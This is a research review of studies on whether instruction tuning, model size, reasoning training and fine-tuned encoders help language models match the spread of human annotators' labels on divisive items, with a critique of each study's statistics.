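Hu and colleagues sorted the questions by the normalised entropy of people's answers, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are spread evenly. They measured how much tuning changed the score across the 13 pairs of models. Where people agreed most, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank as entropy rose and reached zero at about 0.8. Above that, tuning lowered the score. The correlation between entropy and gain was −0.94.

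That correlation appears to come from averages over groups of questions, so it doesn't show how predictable the gain is for a single question. In a separate analysis of individual questions, entropy, dataset and model together explained only 17% of the variation in how far the models' answers were from people's.

The crossing point of 0.8 is above the average normalised entropy in all three parts of ChaosNLI, which is about 0.41 on the abductive items, 0.50 on SNLI and 0.68 on MNLI, as calculated from the scores of the uniform guess. The Cuba item, which split 69 to 31, has an entropy of 0.56. If the crossing point were the same for inference items as for the whole benchmark, tuning would help on the average item in each part and hurt only on the most divided items.

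The advantage of base models on divided questions does not necessarily show that they can identify which questions divide people. As the normalised entropy of the human labels rose from 0 to 1, the total variation distance from those labels fell by about 0.25 for base models and rose by about 0.10 for tuned models. But the distance for a uniform guess also falls over this range, by at least 0.5. A base model whose answers were always fairly spread out would show part of that fall even if they did not depend on the question.

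Hu and colleagues also tried to separate the harm from narrowing from the other effects of tuning. In a mediation analysis, they first estimated how much tuning changes the entropy of a model's answers, then how the score depends on that entropy and on tuning itself.

| Effect of instruction tuning | Points on the SimBench score |
|---|---|
| Through lower entropy | −1.74 |
| Everything else (the direct effect) | +6.46 |
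| Total | +4.72 |

Tuning lowered normalised entropy by 0.11. Each unit of entropy corresponded to a gain of 15.6 points, so the drop accounts for the loss of about 1.7 points. Hu and colleagues attribute the direct effect to better instruction-following and better understanding of the group that the prompt describes.

The estimated effects plausibly have the right signs, but their magnitudes are less certain. The direct effect includes the effect of switching from letter probabilities to written percentages. The analysis also adjusts for model family, dataset and human entropy, but not for model size. Several of the smallest models in the benchmark appear only as base models, and the largest Llama appears only as a tuned model, so some of the apparent benefit of tuning could come from size.

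The average gain from tuning is only about 1.5 points across the 13 pairs in the first table, which match each base model with a tuned one of the same size. But the effect depends so much on model size, from −24 points for the smallest OLMo to +15 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, that no single number can summarize it.

### Majority labels improve more reliably than distributions

Lee and colleagues' larger instruction-tuned models did better on average but worse on contested items. Ni and colleagues tested whether this also happens with other kinds of labels, using post-trained models with 8, 14, 32, 70 and 671 billion parameters.

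The experiments used five tasks, each with two possible answers. One task is to decide whether a post is hate speech, and another is to choose the more helpful of two chatbot replies. The other three are to decide whether a Reddit comment expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotion, with a separate task for each. Each task had a sample of 1,000 random items and a sample of 200 contested ones.

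Ni and colleagues had each model write a prediction of the percentage of annotators who would say yes. They varied whether the prompt included solved examples and how the model reasoned. Some RLHF models answered directly, others were prompted to reason first, and a third group had been trained to reason, either with RLVR or on the output of a model trained with RLVR. Five tasks, two kinds of prompt and three reasoning conditions gave 30 settings. In each, they correlated performance with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

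| Measure | Settings in which performance rose with size |
|---|---|
| Match with the majority label (F1 score) | 26 of 30 (87%) |
| Variance correlation | 22 of 30 (73%) |
| Distance from people, random items | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Distance from people, contested items | 17 of 30 (57%) |

Increasing model size most reliably helped models predict the majority label. It least reliably helped them match human label distributions on contested items, where the results were close to an even split.

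Negative emotion was the clearest exception. On random items, larger models' label distributions were farther from people's in all six settings, and larger models were also worse at identifying which comments people disagreed on. However, they matched the majority label better in five of the six. Across all tasks, distance increased with size in nine settings, including these six.

On contested items, the effect of size varied with the kind of post-training. Distance from the human label distribution shrank with size in 8 of 10 settings for the reasoning-trained models, 6 of 10 for the chat models that answered directly, and only 3 of 10 for the chat models that reasoned first. These counts could easily change with so few settings, but they suggest that size does not affect all post-trained models in the same way.

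These comparisons don't isolate size very well, because the models come from three families. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter models are Llamas, the 14- and 32-billion ones are Qwens, and the 671-billion one is DeepSeek's own, a mixture of experts that uses about 37 billion parameters per token. DeepSeek's model is also so much larger than the others that it accounts for more than half of the spread in size, so each correlation depends heavily on how it compares with the rest.

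Each correlation also rests on only five models, so it has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. Only one of the 60 correlations for distance does. Ni and colleagues report that the overall tendencies are significant, but the 30 settings reuse the same models and items, so they provide less evidence than 30 separate experiments would.

Another problem is that Ni and colleagues chose the contested items using small panels. If 80% of people would say yes to an item, a panel of five still splits three to two about a quarter of the time. Such items enter the contested set by chance, and a model that correctly predicts 80% gets a large error on them. Some of the weak trend could therefore come from larger models being right about items that were never very divisive. This is a much smaller concern for Lee and colleagues' disputed set, which is based on 100 labels per item.

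### Training for checkable answers

Reasoning-trained models did worse than their RLHF counterparts on contested items, winning only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. Results on random items were mixed. Longer reasoning rarely led to a significant improvement.

To look for the reason, Ni and colleagues examined 40 items on which DeepSeek's reasoning-trained model, R1, and its chat model, V3, gave different answers. In 85% of cases, R1 focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as something everyone would apply in the same way. V3 gave more weight to annotators' different backgrounds. This pattern is consistent with training on problems that each have one right answer, but it rests on the researchers' own reading of a small sample.

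Asking the chat models to reason first usually improved them, so reasoning itself is not the cause. Without solved examples in the prompt, their average distance on contested items was 0.26 when they answered directly and 0.21 when they reasoned, compared with 0.25 for the reasoning-trained models. On SimBench, extra reasoning made almost no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it reasoned first, and OpenAI's o4-mini's rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning effort.

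On contested items, the models' average distances of 0.21 to 0.26 are all worse than a constant guess of 50% would achieve. The minority share on these items is at least one third, so that guess can never miss by more than 0.17, and it misses by 0.10 on an item that splits three to two. Post-trained models of every kind were overconfident on these items.

### Small models trained on human labels

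Ni and colleagues also trained two small BERT-type encoders, ModernBERT-large and DeBERTa-v3-large, to predict the share of annotators who said yes. Each has about 0.4 billion parameters and was trained on thousands of items with several labels each. The table lists the better encoder's score first, then the best score from a prompted model of any size.

| Task | Variance correlation | Distance, random items | Distance, contested items |
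|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.02, 0.23 | 0.27, 0.23 | 0.09, 0.18 |
| Hate speech | 0.55, 0.46 | 0.12, 0.14 | 0.25, 0.17 |
| Positive emotion | 0.34, 0.27 | 0.18, 0.20 | 0.15, 0.18 |
| Negative emotion | 0.53, 0.44 | 0.17, 0.21 | 0.15, 0.16 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.29, 0.18 | 0.19, 0.23 | 0.14, 0.16 |

On hate speech and all three emotion tasks, an encoder matched human label distributions more closely than the prompted models did on random items, and it was better at identifying the items people disagreed on. The encoder had less than a thousandth of the parameters of the largest prompted model, which suggests that the right training data can matter more than size.

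The contested column is weaker evidence for the encoders. On helpfulness, their variance correlation was close to zero, so they could barely predict which pairs of replies would divide people. Their distance of 0.09 on contested pairs is about what a constant guess near 50% would achieve. The prompted models' predictions were more informative on this task but still scored worse on its contested pairs, because they strongly favored one reply.

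### Confidence in labels that nobody chose

*The Ghost Annotator* defines a ghost prediction as a label that none of an item's annotators chose. The study tests instruction-tuned Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion on four content moderation datasets, labeled on four- or five-point scales.

The study measures confidence with a non-conformity score, which compares a prediction with the model's predictions on a separate calibration set. A high score means that the prediction is unusual and the model is uncertain. The smaller models were more confident across all predictions, but the larger models were more confident when only ghost predictions were counted.

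Whether a model makes a ghost prediction depends only on its top label and on whether any annotator chose that label, so ghost predictions don't measure the distance between the model's distribution and the annotators'. Suppose three of five annotators choose 2 on the scale and two choose 3. One model gives 2 a probability of 0.95 and 4 a probability of 0.05. Another gives 0.33 to 2, 0.32 to 3 and 0.35 to 4. Only the second makes a ghost prediction, because its top label is 4, yet it is closer to the annotators, with a total variation distance of 0.35 against 0.40 for the first.

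The rate of ghost predictions also depends on how many people labelled each item. The offensiveness dataset has about 32 annotators per item, who together chose 92% of the available labels on average, so a model that answered at random would make a ghost prediction only 8% of the time. In the violence dataset, which has about six annotators per item, the same model would make one 65% of the time.

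The comparison of confidence also has a selection problem. A larger model usually makes fewer ghost predictions, so the two averages cover different items. The larger model may avoid the mistakes that the smaller model made with low confidence and repeat the ones it made with high confidence. Its average confidence would then be higher even if its confidence on each repeated mistake were the same as the smaller model's. Comparing the models only on items where both made a ghost prediction would test this.

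The introduction's summary of results overstates the evidence by describing larger models as diverging more from human annotations, although they generally made fewer ghost predictions. The study suggests that larger models absorb the norms of a cultural majority during pretraining, but it included no base models, so its results can't distinguish this explanation from an effect of post-training. The size pattern itself is only suggestive, because the study tested just two sizes in each of two families, and the Llama models came from different releases (3.2 and 3.1).

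### Emotion labels and panels of judges

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) claim in the abstract of *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* that closing the gap between models and people requires fine-tuning on the task, "not model scale". They used Reddit comments with 28 possible emotion labels and sampled 40 answers per comment from each prompted model.

| Model | Jensen-Shannon divergence from people (base 2) | Correlation between model and human entropy |
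|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.20 |

The results support the first half of the claim better than the second. Each of the four prompted models comes from a different developer, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of theirs, so the study doesn't compare sizes. It does show that two models with about 8 billion parameters can differ by 0.13, which is more than the range among the other three prompted models. Scale might still help within one model family.

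Even the advantage of fine-tuning may be overstated. RoBERTa was fine-tuned on the training portion of the same collection, and Inoshita and colleagues say they drew their 2,000 test comments from the collection as a whole. Unless they excluded the training portion, RoBERTa had already been trained on some of the test comments and their labels. Its lead was also largest where all annotators agreed, with a divergence of 0.10, compared with 0.31 to 0.56 for the prompted models.

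Li and colleagues tested a panel of 32 models on ChaosNLI but didn't compare them by size, so their results don't show a size trend either. They did find that the most accurate models are not always the best ones to combine. They started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members. They tried four cases at each panel size, three on ChaosNLI and one on toxic comments. In all eight, they found a replacement that made the panel both more accurate and closer to the human label distributions. They removed models ranked between 1st and 6th in accuracy and added models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The strongest models tended to make the same mistakes, so a weaker model that made different mistakes improved the panel more.
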